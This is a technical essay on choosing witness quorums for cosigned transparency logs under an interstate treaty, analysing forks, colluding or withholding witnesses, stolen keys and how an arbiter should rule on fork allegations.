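Möller (2023) worked out quorum sizes for the Sigsum log, assuming that a dishonest witness may either refuse to sign or sign two conflicting versions of the log. If m witnesses are honest, the quorum can't exceed m, since the others may all refuse. To fork the log, the host does best to show each version to half of the honest witnesses and have all the dishonest ones sign both. If only k of n witnesses are honest, a quorum of k is therefore safe when k is more than two thirds of n. The table gives the lowest such quorum for up to ten witnesses, and its last row is the difference between the first two.

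| Witnesses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quorum | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Dishonest witnesses tolerated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Möller remarks that there is no redundancy with fewer than four witnesses. With three or fewer, every witness has to sign, so one refusal or power cut stops the log. Tolerating a second dishonest witness takes seven witnesses, so adding a fifth or sixth is not enough.

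Möller also warns against setting the quorum lower than the table does. A rule of 5 of 8, for example, is safe against forks only if at least seven of the eight witnesses are honest. If only five are honest, the host can show one version of the log to two of them and another version to the other three. The three dishonest witnesses sign both, so the versions get five and six signatures. If six are honest, the host can show each version to three of them, and the two dishonest witnesses bring both versions to five signatures.

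The worked examples in the KERI specification (Trust Over IP, 2026) match the table. They start with a threshold of three for four witnesses, then raise it to four when the owner replaces one witness with two new ones, bringing the total to five.

Dahlberg (January 2025) proposed a majority rule for a Sigsum log, under which 8 of 15 witnesses must sign. Any two sets of eight must share at least one witness, but that witness may be dishonest and sign two conflicting versions of the log. Möller pointed out that a dishonest log needs to compromise only one witness to get enough signatures on both versions. It shows each version to a different seven of the fourteen honest witnesses, and the compromised witness signs both, so each version has eight signatures.

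Möller still thought the rule was a reasonable starting point. The witnesses were dedicated devices, and their weakest point may have been their software updates. An attacker who could tamper with the updates might take over all of the devices as easily as one, in which case a higher quorum would not help. Dahlberg replied that the rule was meant for users who verify signatures, and that monitors, which watch the log, should behave differently. A treaty could make a similar distinction by having inspectors collect checkpoints from every witness, even if other readers rely on a quorum.

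A treaty should not copy the 8-of-15 rule, because a host may well have one friendly government among its witnesses. Raising the quorum to nine would block a fork even if two witnesses signed both versions of the log, since any two sets of nine out of fifteen share at least three witnesses. An honest host could still get its log approved if six witnesses refused to sign.

### Three treaties

In the simplest bilateral treaty, A hosts the log and its rival B is the only witness, so the quorum is one. B has no reason to sign two conflicting versions of the log for A, so A can't get both accepted. But B has a veto, because no checkpoint is valid without its signature.

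Adding A's ally C as another witness does not remove B's veto safely. If both must sign, B keeps its veto and C gains one. If one signature is enough, A can fork the log by showing one version to B and another to C, and each can sign its version without breaking the protocol. To remove B's veto without allowing forks, A and B need to replace C with two neutral states, D and E, and set a quorum of two out of three. D and E can then validate an honest checkpoint even if B refuses to sign. A fork would fail because the two versions need four signatures in total, and each of the three witnesses will sign only one version.

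In practice, A and B may not find two states that they both consider neutral. Suppose they settle on C and D, and C is willing to double-sign for A. C signs both versions of A's log, B signs one and D signs the other, so each version gets two signatures and the fork passes.

With one possible withholder and one possible double-signer, the formula requires four witnesses, here B, C, D and E, and a quorum of three. If B refuses to sign an honest checkpoint, C, D and E can still supply the three signatures. If A forks its log and C signs both versions, A needs two more signatures on each, or four in total, but B, D and E will each sign only one version. So if one version gets three signatures, the other gets at most two. A reader who receives the version with two will reject it, but may not know whether A forked the log or two witnesses refused to sign. With a quorum of two, A could get both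 versions accepted, while a quorum of four would let B block an honest checkpoint by refusing to sign.

A larger treaty might have three possible withholders and two possible double-signers, which requires nine witnesses and a quorum of six. If A's three rivals refuse to sign, its two allies and four neutral states still make six. If A tries to fork the log, its allies sign both versions, and each version needs four more signatures. There are only seven other witnesses and each signs only one version, so if one version gets six signatures, the other gets at most five.

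Eight witnesses would not be enough. Three of them might refuse to sign, so the quorum could be no higher than five. A could then get five signatures on each version of the log from its two allies and a different three of the other six witnesses.

The 6-of-9 rule works only if the parties correctly judge which witnesses might sign two conflicting versions of a log and which might withhold their signatures. If one neutral state is a third double-signer, A can split the remaining six witnesses evenly between two versions and collect six signatures on each. The rule also depends on A's allies signing an honest log. If they might refuse too, five witnesses could withhold, and the parties would need thirteen witnesses with a quorum of eight. If all five unreliable states might either double-sign or withhold, the parties would need sixteen witnesses with a quorum of eleven.

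In all these examples, the parties need one more neutral state than there are rivals that might refuse to sign. This holds whenever rivals only withhold signatures and allies only double-sign, because the minimum of 2w + d + 1 witnesses then includes w rivals and d allies, and the other w + 1 must be neutral. Adding allies does not change this, because each ally raises both the number of witnesses and the quorum by one. A could leave out its two allies and use a 4-of-7 rule with the same four neutral states, unless the allies insist on taking part.

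A rival's signature has extra credibility, but having more rivals as witnesses makes the search for neutral states harder because the parties need more of them. The proofs don't account for the extra credibility because they count every signature equally.

If several states host logs under the same treaty, each host has its own rivals and allies. With ten states, each could host a log with the other nine as witnesses. A rule of 6 of 9 would work for all ten logs only if no host had more than three possible withholders or more than two possible double-signers among its witnesses. Otherwise, the treaty would need a separate witness list or quorum for some of the logs.

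### When each state sets its own acceptance rule

So far every reader has used the same list and the same quorum. Sovereign states might prefer to decide for themselves which cosignatures to trust. Suppose one state requires k₁ signatures and another requires k₂, and their lists contain N different witnesses in total. A fork that deceives them both is impossible only if

k₁ + k₂ − N > d

In the treaty with nine witnesses, suppose one government accepts five signatures while another requires six. The two sets of signers may then share only 5 + 6 − 9 = 2 witnesses, which is no more than the number of double-signers, so A can show the governments different versions. A's two allies sign both, four other witnesses sign the stricter government's version, and the remaining three sign the more lenient government's. The stricter government can end up with a different history from its treaty partner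 even though it followed the safe rule.

Different witness lists are more dangerous. If one government accepts any three of B, C, D and E, and another accepts any three of D, E, F and G, each 3-of-4 rule is sound on its own. But A can get B, C and D to sign one version of its log and E, F and G to sign another, without any witness signing both. The same thing can happen if the parties replace two of the four witnesses and some readers keep using the old list. KERI lets a log's owner change both the witnesses and the threshold over time. Under a treaty, all readers should switch lists at the same checkpoint, and new witnesses should start from that checkpoint instead of from an empty record.

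*Cobalt*, a protocol for open networks whose participants choose whom to trust, also treats the required overlap as a condition on each pair of participants. It cites work by Chase and MacBrough showing that an earlier algorithm for such networks could get stuck even with no faulty participants, and stay stuck until someone intervened by hand.

A cosigned log can get stuck too, even if everyone uses the same list. Suppose A restores an old backup by mistake and adds different entries to it. Two of its four witnesses have signed the original version, and the other two have signed the new one. All four are honest, so none of them will switch, and neither version can reach three signatures. The treaty would need a procedure for restarting the log.

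These thresholds protect a reader who sees one checkpoint with its cosignatures and consults nobody else. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* notes that consensus is easier when the parties who rely on it stay online and can message each other. Governments that exchange checkpoints can still discover a fork that has met the quorum, though perhaps only after one of them has acted on the false version.

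### What the numbers assume

The derivation holds for any d double-signers, whether they act separately or together. Independence matters when the parties estimate d. Suppose each of nine witnesses independently has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that at least three are compromised, which is enough to defeat a rule requiring six of nine signatures, is about 0.8 per cent. But if all nine run the same software and an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting it, the chance of a successful fork is 5 per cent, and adding more witnesses with the same software would not reduce it.

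Clement and colleagues expect that tolerating one or a few uncorrelated failures will usually be enough, but say there may be no feasible way to tolerate a software bug that gives an intruder control of every machine. Governments could reduce this risk by each writing their own witness software, but those in the same alliance may still fail together.

The numbers w and d cover different periods. The parties need to set w to the largest number of witnesses that might withhold their signatures from the same checkpoint, including any whose machines are down at the time. But d has to include every witness that might double-sign at any point in the life of the log. A government that signed honestly in 2027 could become A's ally in 2035 and cosign a doctored version of the old record with a false date, and it would then count towards d. Witnesses can limit this risk by replacing their keys every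 year and destroying the old ones, so that any later signature has to carry a later date.

A witness can also double-sign by accident. If it loses its records and restores an old backup, it may sign a version that conflicts with one it has already signed. Clement and colleagues count a machine that sends wrong replies because of corrupted data as a commission failure. A treaty should also allow for at least one such accident, even if its parties expect no collusion.

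*Consistency-or-Die*, by Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues, questions whether small, publicly known groups of witnesses can be trusted. It studies logs of encryption keys for messaging apps, where existing proposals rely on 10 to 50 outside auditors and assume that at least two thirds are honest. The paper considers such groups highly inadequate for a service like WhatsApp because an adversary could corrupt the members. It proposes choosing a new group at random from all users in each round and keeping its members secret until they sign. States can't copy this method, since there are fewer than 200 possible witnesses and the host would know them all.

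Their protocol also gives up any guarantee that messages will get through. A user who receives too few valid endorsements, or one that conflicts with the user's own version, permanently stops taking part. Losing one user among a billion may be acceptable, but if a treaty ended whenever a checkpoint fell short of its quorum, a few governments could end it by refusing to sign.

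## Proofs and rules on collusion between allied witnesses

The formula for the number of witnesses counts states, but allied states rarely act separately. They share enemies, act on the same intelligence, often buy equipment from the same suppliers and sometimes keep it in the same data centres. A single political decision, false report or break-in can therefore change how all of them sign.

Alliances between witnesses can make a rule much more likely to be defeated. The 0.8 per cent chance of defeating a 6-of-9 rule assumed nine independent witnesses. Suppose instead that the nine form three alliances of three, and each alliance has a 5 per cent chance of all three members siding with the host. One alliance is enough to defeat the rule, so the chance of defeat is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

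No such treaty is in operation, so the available examples are civilian. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the first ready-made acceptance rule that Sigsum published for production use. The three companies that run its witnesses have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges as a weakness.

### Allies who sign twice and rivals who refuse together

The host's allies can sign two conflicting versions of the log so that both pass, and allied rivals can withhold their signatures together so that an honest log fails. Let a be the number of witnesses allied with the host, r the number of rivals and s the number of neutral states. If every witness counts, the parties need s ≥ r + 1, whatever the value of a.

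This assumes that every neutral state is reliable. If either side can buy or coerce up to g of them, those g might double-sign or withhold signatures. Then w rises from r to r + g and d rises from a to a + g, so the condition n ≥ 2w + d + 1 gives s ≥ r + 3g + 1.

The parties need fewer neutral states if they count only those states' signatures, because neither the allies' double-signing nor the rivals' refusals then affect the result. They need 3g + 1 neutral states and a quorum of 2g + 1, as they would if the two blocs did not exist.

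Suppose the witnesses include three allies of A and four rivals.

| Unreliable neutral states | Neutral states needed if every witness counts | Neutral states needed if only they count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (quorum of 8 of 12) | 1 (quorum of 1 of 1) |
| 1 | 8 (quorum of 10 of 15) | 4 (quorum of 3 of 4) |
| 2 | 11 (quorum of 12 of 18) | 7 (quorum of 5 of 7) |

Counting only neutral states requires four fewer of them in every row, one fewer for each rival. The smaller group is no easier to corrupt. Under the 10-of-15 rule, A can fork the log with its three allies and two neutral states, and the four rivals can block it with two neutral states. Under the 3-of-4 rule, forking and blocking also take two neutral states each. If the parties found eight neutral states, they could count only those and set a quorum of six. Blocking the log would then take three of them, and forking it would take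 four.

Rivals could still cosign under such a rule, and A would still value their signatures as receipts, but checkpoints would depend only on a few neutral governments. The drawback is that, with a 3-of-4 rule, A and its rivals know which four governments to pressure, and a small state that relies on one side for trade or protection may not stay neutral for long.

### Which witnesses might fail together

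A rule based on numbers treats every group of g neutral states as equally likely to fail together. Malkhi and Reiter's theory of quorums drops this assumption. Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, restate it in terms of fail-prone sets, which are the largest groups of witnesses that might fail together. A quorum is then any of several named groups whose signatures are enough, and the groups have to meet two conditions:

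- Whichever fail-prone set fails, any two quorums share at least one witness outside it.
- Whichever fail-prone set fails, at least one quorum contains none of its members.

Quorums like this exist only if no three fail-prone sets together include every witness. Cachin and Tackmann credit the condition to Malkhi and Reiter and to Hirt and Maurer, who had independently described failures in the same way.

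The number three arises because a fork can involve three fail-prone sets, F₁, F₂ and F₃. The log has to survive a refusal by everyone in any one of these sets, so the witnesses outside F₁ must be enough to approve a checkpoint, and so must the witnesses outside F₂. A host can therefore show one version to everyone outside F₁ and another to everyone outside F₂. Only witnesses that are in neither F₁ nor F₂ see both versions. If all of those witnesses are in F₃, they might all double-sign, and the fork would succeed.

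In this argument, F₁ and F₂ do harm only by withholding, and F₃ only by double-signing. If a treaty's rivals only withhold and its host's allies only double-sign, F₁ and F₂ are both the rival bloc and F₃ is the allied bloc. A single reliable neutral state is then outside all three, so the table shows a quorum of one. A rule that counts every witness equally has to allow for any r witnesses refusing. F₁ and F₂ could then be two different groups, so the rule needs r + 1 neutral states.

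The same test can reveal a weakness among the neutral states. Suppose D, E, F and G are neutral and use a 3-of-4 rule, but D and E rent space in the same data centre. The log can survive a power cut there only if signatures from F and G are enough, and it can survive a refusal by F only if signatures from D, E and G are enough. G is the only witness in both groups, so it alone could fork the log by signing both versions. No rule for these four witnesses is safe, because {D, E}, {F} and {G} together include all of them.

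Adding a fifth neutral state, H, solves the problem, but only if the rule considers which states sign as well as how many. If the quorum is four, a power cut at the data centre blocks the log. If the quorum is three, D and E can sign both versions, and A needs only one more signature on each. A safe rule would accept either F, G and H together, or D and E with any two of the other three. A rule that only counted signatures would need seven neutral states to survive the failure of any two.

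For the same reason, the number of alliances can matter more than the number of states. If every witness belongs to one of three alliances, and any one alliance might double-sign or withhold signatures as a whole, no rule is safe, however many members each alliance has. For example, twelve states in four alliances of three can safely use an 8-of-12 rule, but no rule is safe if the same states form three alliances of four.

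### When each government names its own suspects

Governments may disagree about which witnesses to suspect. A's rivals would name its allies, and the allies would name the rivals. Cachin and Tackmann let each party draw up its own fail-prone sets, which are groups of witnesses it thinks might fail together, and derive its own quorums from them. This works only if, for every pair of parties, any set the first suspects, any set the second suspects, and any group both think might fail together leave out at least one witness when combined.

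A treaty with three allies, four rivals and four neutral states can pass this test. Suppose the rivals suspect A's three allies and any one neutral state, while the allies suspect the four rivals and any one neutral state. Both sides expect only a single neutral state to fail, so the three groups include at most three of the four neutral states. Each side would accept a checkpoint signed by its own bloc and three neutral states. Any two sets of three neutral states share at least two members, and at most one of those is unreliable, so A cannot deceive both sides with different versions.

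The parties still need four neutral states, so private lists don't reduce the number required. They also give the rivals an excuse to reject a checkpoint, because a government whose rule requires its own bloc's signatures can withhold them. A treaty could let governments use private rules for their own decisions but require arbitrators to count only the neutral states' signatures.

Cachin and Tackmann's guarantee covers only parties that allowed for the failures that actually occur. They call these parties wise and other honest parties naive. In one of their examples with six parties, the sender of a message and one other party are faulty. Three of the other parties allowed for this and the fourth did not. One wise party accepts the sender's message and the other two never receive a quorum, but the naive party accepts a different message. A government that trusts the wrong ally could likewise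 accept a false history even if it followed its own rule.

Private lists may also have to be very similar. On the Ripple payment network, each validating server has its own list of servers it trusts. Cachin and Tackmann report that early work put the necessary overlap between two lists at 20 per cent. A later analysis raised this to more than 40 per cent, and Chase and MacBrough raised it to 90 per cent. But Ripple's servers have to agree on which payments to process, which is harder than cosigning a log whose host has already ordered the entries.

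In *Symmetry all the way down*, Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026) work out which tasks benefit from private lists. Private lists allow a system to tolerate some failures that no common list can. In one example, three of five parties fail, but one of the remaining two is still protected because its own rule needs only those two. They prove that in these extra cases only simple tasks are possible, such as consistent broadcast. Consistent broadcast ensures that adequately protected parties never accept different messages, although some may accept none.

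Cosigning closely resembles consistent broadcast, because each witness endorses what the host sent and each reader waits for a quorum. Private lists might therefore help governments that only want to avoid accepting conflicting versions. But they would offer no advantage if the treaty also promised that once one government accepts a checkpoint, the others will too. That guarantee is closer to reliable broadcast, for which Amores-Sesar and colleagues prove that a suitable common rule tolerates every failure that private lists tolerate.

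The paper also shows how to build the common rule. It starts with any party's quorum, replaces each member with one of that member's own quorums, and requires signatures from everyone who then appears. Each government would have to know every other government's list, and few would want to publish which allies they suspect. If the lists stay private, parties can lie about them or tell different parties different things, and the paper leaves open whether its method could work then.

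### Evidence that a witness signed both versions

A witness that signs two conflicting versions of a log leaves signed evidence against itself. Under *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness that issues the newer type of cosignature states that the tree is consistent with every other view of the log it has observed. If one key has signed two trees of the same size with different roots, the two statements can't both be true, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. If the sizes differ, someone also has to show that the larger tree does not extend the smaller one. A difference in the optional lines at the end of a checkpoint proves nothing, because the newer signatures do not cover them. Rivals that withhold cosignatures together leave no comparable evidence.

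Two signatures contradict each other only if the same key made both, so a state with two keys could avoid a contradiction by signing each version of a log with a different key. A treaty should therefore allow each state only one key per log at a time. When a state replaces its key, the treaty should also count everything the old key signed as signed by the new one.

The overlap between quorums is also the minimum number of double-signers that comparing the two versions would expose. A successful fork under a 6-of-9 rule leaves the signatures of at least three governments on both versions, and one under a 3-of-4 rule leaves at least two. The risk of exposure might deter an ally, but only if someone is likely to see both versions. If A shows one version to its rivals and the other to an arbitrator, each sees a valid signature from A's ally and has no reason to suspect a second one.

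The civilian protocol makes this easy for the host. According to *tlog witness*, the C2SP text of the witness protocol, only logs and sometimes monitors should need to contact witnesses directly. The cosignatures therefore normally go back to the host, which can choose who sees them. Möller points out that if a client and a monitor trust disjoint sets of witnesses, the log can show the two sets completely different trees without anyone noticing. Even if both versions are later discovered, no witness has signed both, so the evidence implicates only the host.

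Möller suggests making the host commit to a checkpoint before it learns which witness is asking for it. Suppose the host has forked its log into two versions that always have the same number of entries, with four honest witnesses following one version and three following the other. If the requests are anonymous, the host has to guess which version each witness follows. Its chance of getting all seven right is 1 in 35, and each wrong guess gives a witness a signed checkpoint that conflicts with the one it already has. In the C2SP protocol, however, the host contacts the witnesses and so knows who they are. To make the requests anonymous, governments would need to have the witnesses contact the host instead, through a shared relay that hides where each request came from.

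Exchanging cosigned checkpoints directly is simpler. Rivals would give away little, since each already receives checkpoints from the host. Connecting every pair of nine witnesses would take 36 channels, but 14 well-chosen channels are enough if at most two witnesses might double-sign and hide what they know. The other seven are still connected, directly or through one another, so if they have been shown two versions of the log, at least one witness who saw the first has a direct channel to one who saw the second.

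### Rules that force diversity

Some civilian systems prevent one organisation from being counted more than once. Sigstore's *package v1*, which defines settings for a software-signing system, requires clients to group services by operator, so two proofs from logs with the same operator count as one. Google's Chrome browser similarly requires website certificates to have proofs from logs run by at least two operators.

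A treaty could likewise count each alliance only once, but the parties would have to decide what counts as an alliance's signature. If one member's signature is enough, A can show one version to one member and a second version to another. Even if both members are honest, their alliance then counts towards both versions, as a double-signer would. Requiring more than half of an alliance's members to sign prevents this unless some of them double-sign.

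Groups can also contain other groups. In a message to the Sigsum mailing list, a developer named Giulio sketched a format for such rules, intended for a browser extension. In the example, one log reaches its quorum if two of three X witnesses and one of three Y witnesses sign, or if a witness called Z1 signs alone. The example was exploratory, but a treaty should avoid a rule like it, because A could show one version to Z1 and another to the X and Y witnesses, and each version would reach the quorum without any witness signing both.

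The following table applies several grouped rules to a treaty with three allies, four rivals and four neutral states. It assumes the allies may double-sign, the rivals may withhold signatures and the neutral states follow the protocol.

| Signatures required | Can the rivals block an honest log? | Can A get two versions accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| Any 7 of 11 | No | Yes |
| Any 8 of 11 | Yes | No |
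| At least one from each bloc | Yes | Yes |
| A majority of each bloc | Yes | No |
| A majority of any two blocs | No | Yes |
| 3 of the 4 neutral states | No | No |

If the log needs one signature from each bloc, the rivals can block it by all refusing to sign, and A can fork it by showing different versions to different members of the same bloc. Requiring a majority of each bloc prevents the fork, but two of the four rivals can then block the log, since a majority is three. If majorities of any two blocs are enough, A's allies can approve one version with the rivals and another with the neutral states.

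The last rule still works if one of the four neutral states is unreliable, but not if two are. The parties therefore need a way to change the list when a neutral state joins an alliance. Rudberg explains that Sigsum never changes a named policy after releasing it, and gives each new version a new name so that any proof that once passed still passes. A treaty could number its witness lists in the same way, apply each new list only to later checkpoints, and require the departing state to destroy its old key.

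## What can be proved when a state alleges a fork

Rival state B can prove that host A forked its log by producing two checkpoints that both carry A's signature and can't both belong to one log. Anyone with A's public key can check them without trusting B. B can't fabricate such a pair without A's signing key, but it can still accuse an honest host without proof.

### What the formal guarantees cover

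Chase and Meiklejohn (2016), in *Transparency Overlays and Applications*, define the security of a log through three games that an attacker tries to win:

- Non-frameability: the attacker wins by producing evidence against an honest log that passes verification.
- Consistency: a dishonest log wins if two observers have conflicting views of it and their evidence still fails verification.
- Accountability: a dishonest log wins if it promised to include an entry, the observers find the entry missing, and their evidence still fails.

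Evidence of a fork is two checkpoints with the log's signature and a short proof that they conflict. An attacker could frame an honest log only by forging its signature or faking that proof. Accountability matters less for a host that writes its own entries, but it would apply if A had to log data from a monitoring device and sign a receipt for each item.

Non-frameability carries over to a treaty unchanged, but consistency does not. In Chase and Meiklejohn's design, an observer with the full list of entries produces the proof of conflict, but a witness state has only checkpoints and a few hashes. If B has a checkpoint for seven entries and E has one for six, B can't show on its own that the first six entries behind its checkpoint differ from E's.

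Padding solves most of this problem. If A pads every hourly batch to 100,000 entries, all checkpoints for the same hour cover a log of the same size, and two different roots for that hour prove a fork. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026), a design that detects forks through users' contacts, relies on a similar rule. Its server signs one digest per period, so two different digests for the same period prove misconduct. If B missed hour six and E missed hour seven, they can still compare checkpoints in Mih's format, because the signed checkpoint for hour seven also includes the log's size and commitment at hour six. Alternatively, A could send the witnesses the hash of every entry, which is about 28 gigabytes a year at 100,000 entries an hour, and B could then compute the root for any earlier size itself.

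*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which computers that don't trust one another keep tamper-evident logs and audit them. A computer "exposes" another when it has proof of a fault, and "suspects" it when the other has not answered. The system guarantees that a correct computer never exposes another correct one or suspects it forever, since an answer ends the suspicion. *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by the same three researchers, says that this kind of evidence can resolve cases where two machines accuse each other.

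This guarantee would be less useful in a treaty, because it limits what correct computers conclude, and a hostile government can keep declaring its suspicions after A has answered. It also assumes that nobody can forge a correct computer's signature. *The Fault Detection Problem* uses a weaker definition of accuracy, under which a system may wrongly expose a correct computer as long as the exposure isn't permanent. That would be a poor rule for states, since a government might impose sanctions before the arbiter withdrew the finding.

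### Accusations without a conflicting pair

B may say that it saw a second checkpoint but be unable to produce it. Even a recording of the connection that delivered it may not help. A tutorial on transparency.dev gives the example of a server that sends unsigned statements over an encrypted connection. If two of them conflict, its operator can deny having written either. A can show that its log is consistent, but this does not rule out another version. An arbiter can therefore find the claim unproven but not false.

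B can publish the checkpoint without saying how it obtained it, if it is worried about exposing an intelligence source. The arbiter doesn't need to know, because the signature is equally valid whoever found the checkpoint. A would have to see the checkpoint to answer the allegation, but wouldn't have to learn where it came from.

B may instead complain that A has failed to supply a consistency proof. In PeerReview, such a challenge must include two statements signed by the accused, so that everyone can see that a correct machine could answer. Under a similar treaty rule, B would publish two checkpoints of different sizes, and A would have to show that the larger extends the smaller. A valid proof refutes the allegation for everyone. If A does not reply, the arbiter can record a failure to answer but not a fork, because A may have lost data or its connection.

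B could harass A with repeated challenges, but A can answer them all at once by proving that each checkpoint extends the one before it. Together, these proofs show that every later checkpoint extends every earlier one. Ten years of hourly checkpoints would require about 88,000 proofs of under a kilobyte each, or less than 90 megabytes in total.

A proof that fails is not evidence against A, because nobody signs the hashes in it. B could change a hash and claim that A had sent it that way. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a witness authenticates the checkpoint but not the rest of the request, so anyone with a copy of A's latest checkpoint could send it to a witness with an invalid proof. An honest witness might then conclude that A had tampered with the log.

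*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) describes a related attack, in which someone on the network replays an old message from an honest log, so that a check fails and the log is blamed. The paper's model rules this out by assuming a private channel, and real certificate logs use encrypted connections. The attack would be especially effective under Mih's rule that a witness must treat a mismatch with the last checkpoint it accepted as evidence of tampering. A third country could start a dispute by resending one of A's old checkpoints. Witnesses should therefore search their archives for a suspicious checkpoint and ask A for a fresh proof before they accuse A.

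### Stolen keys

If B steals A's key, A is no longer protected against false proof of a fork. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) warns that a thief with a log's keys can show false versions to chosen victims without the operator's knowledge. B could forge a conflicting checkpoint without inventing a plausible history, by taking the size of a genuine checkpoint, using 32 random bytes as the root and signing the result with A's key. A's failure to produce the entries behind that root would not show its innocence, because a guilty host would not produce them either.

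Two signatures therefore prove that A's key signed both versions, but not who used the key, so a guilty host can claim that its key was stolen. If it instead claims that B forged the second checkpoint, the arbiter can treat that as a claim of theft, because B would have needed A's key unless someone has broken the signature scheme. Treitz and Künnemann's analysis doesn't settle whether the key was stolen. It guarantees that every party it blames is under the attacker's control, but that arguably includes a host whose key the attacker has.

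Cosignatures on the second checkpoint help the arbiter judge whether the fork is real. If only B has cosigned it, B could have made it alone with a key stolen from A, and the arbiter can't tell a forgery from a real fork. If a neutral state has cosigned it too, B would have had to deceive that state or steal its key as well. A neutral state deceived into accepting a forged checkpoint would then reject A's genuine ones, and A would see the rejections within an hour or so. A host that says nothing for weeks and claims theft only after a fork is alleged therefore has a weak case.

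A treaty could make A answerable for everything its key signed before A reported the key stolen. After the report, the arbiter should accept a checkpoint signed with that key only if a state other than the accuser can show that the checkpoint existed before the report. Otherwise, B could steal a retired key in 2030 and use it to sign a checkpoint dated 2028. Under this rule, A could still escape blame for a real fork by showing a second version of its log to B alone and reporting a theft before B shared it. B can prevent this by forwarding each checkpoint to a neutral state as soon as it arrives.

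A also needs a safe way to replace a stolen key. Under Mih's draft, the host announces a new key in a log entry made under the old one. That works for a planned replacement, but a thief could announce its own key the same way. After a theft, the parties would need another method, such as a diplomatic note that gives the new key and the last checkpoint A recognises as genuine.

If the treaty excuses every reported key theft, a guilty host can escape blame by falsely reporting one, but if it excuses none, a rival's intelligence service can put A in breach by stealing a single key. As a compromise, an unresolved claim of theft could trigger an inspection of the disputed period but no penalty.

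### Lost records and honest faults

A witness may make a false accusation in good faith. If B's record of a checkpoint is corrupted and has the right size but the wrong root, A's valid proof will fail B's check, and B will think A has rewritten the log. If B's disk fails and B restores last month's backup, the problem is less dangerous, because A can supply a proof from the older checkpoint.

B can detect a damaged root in its records if it stored the whole checkpoint, because A's signature won't match the damaged root. If B stored only the size and the root, it has no signature from A to support its accusation. A can produce the original checkpoint with B's cosignature on it, and the arbiter can find that B's record is wrong. If B loses its archive, it can rebuild it from other witnesses' copies. But if B claims that the lost archive contained the only copy of a second version of A's log,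 nobody can establish whether it did.

An honest host can also create a real fork, as some certificate logs have done. A server might sign a checkpoint, crash before saving the newest entries, restart from a backup and sign a different checkpoint of the same size. A grace period for repairs would not help, because no consistency proof can connect the two checkpoints. B's evidence in this case is genuine, and the arbiter should find that A forked its log.

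The signatures don't show whether A forked its log deliberately. Haeberlen and colleagues count a computer as faulty whether its hardware failed, its operator misconfigured it or someone tampered with it. An honest host is likely to warn all the witnesses before anyone accuses it, and to open both versions to inspectors. An accident is plausible if the missing entries are everything from the two minutes before a crash, but not if the only difference between the versions is one training run. Either way, A should add whatever it can recover from the abandoned version to the surviving log.

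Some AI records branch legitimately. *VCT* (2026), which describes a system for verifiable chatbot transcripts, cautions that conflicting histories usually indicate a malicious fork in an ordinary log, but not necessarily in a conversation. A host should therefore record each new branch of a conversation as further entries in the same log.

### Rules for handling an accusation

The accuser should have to publish both checkpoints within a short deadline, say 24 hours. An honest accuser can do this easily, since it already has them. The deadline should run from the accusation, not the fork, because evidence may surface years later. In PeerReview, proof of a fault remains valid after the guilty machine has deleted its old entries, but a suspicion can lapse once those entries are gone. A treaty should require the host to keep its entry hashes for as long as the agreement lasts, so that it can't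 escape a late challenge by deleting them.

Witnesses should keep every checkpoint with its signatures. A witness that keeps only the latest one has nothing to compare with an older checkpoint that another state produces. Ten years of hourly checkpoints, each with five quantum-resistant cosignatures, would take up about a gigabyte. A government could still destroy a checkpoint that embarrasses an ally, so several states need copies.

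The host, A, should send its answer to all the witnesses at once, so that B can't plausibly deny that A answered and A can't give different answers to different states. The witnesses should also sign receipts. Treitz and Künnemann note that outsiders can't tell whether a monitor ignored a rogue certificate or never received it, and add signed receipts to their model so that a guilty monitor can be identified. They describe this as a demonstration, not a fully developed proposal.

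If the accuser can't produce two checkpoints signed by the host, the arbiter should record the allegation as unproven. This prevents a finding against the host on the accuser's word alone, but the accuser can still use the allegation politically, as governments have done in arms control. If the host supplies a valid proof, the arbiter should instead record the allegation as refuted. Otherwise, an honest host would build up a long record of unproven allegations, including some it had disproved.

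| Evidence before the arbiter | Finding |
|---|---|
| Fewer than two checkpoints with the host's signature | Unproven |
| Two signed checkpoints of different sizes, with a valid consistency proof | Refuted |
| Two signed checkpoints of different sizes, with no valid proof by the deadline | Failure to answer, fork unproven |
| Two signed checkpoints of the same size with different roots | Fork proved, cause still to be decided |
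| The same, but the host had already reported its key stolen and only the accuser can vouch for one checkpoint | Undecided between fork and forgery |

### A dispute from accusation to finding

Suppose A's witnesses are its rival B, its ally C, and two neutral states, D and E, with a quorum of three. A pads its log to 100,000 entries an hour. At their daily exchange, B and E compare checkpoints for hour 512. A signed both, and both cover 51,200,000 entries, but their root hashes differ. B accuses A of a fork and sends the arbiter both checkpoints the same day.

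The arbiter verifies A's signatures and finds the fork proved. The checkpoints archived by B and E are identical up to hour 498 and different from hour 499 onward, so the two versions differ somewhere in the last 14 hours, or 1.4 million entries. B and D cosigned one version, E cosigned the other, and C cosigned both, so only the first reached the quorum.

A replies that B stole A's key and sent E a false log. If that were true, E would have rejected A's genuine checkpoints every hour since hour 499, and A would have noticed the missing cosignatures. A reported nothing, and E has no record of receiving the first version after hour 498. Stealing A's key also wouldn't explain why C signed both versions. The arbiter rejects the defence as unsupported, although it can't rule out a thief who also blocked A's connection to E and stole C's key.

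A then blames a standby server that had restarted from a backup, which could explain why E received a different version. But C already had a checkpoint of the same size with a different root, so it should have refused to sign the second one unless it had lost its records at the same time. The arbiter asks A to open both versions from hour 499, and A produces only the one that reached the quorum. E can't supply the other because it never had the entries. Treitz and Künnemann found a similar gap in certificate logs, where comparing signed summaries can show that a log presented two versions but not whether the authority that issued a certificate had also cheated.

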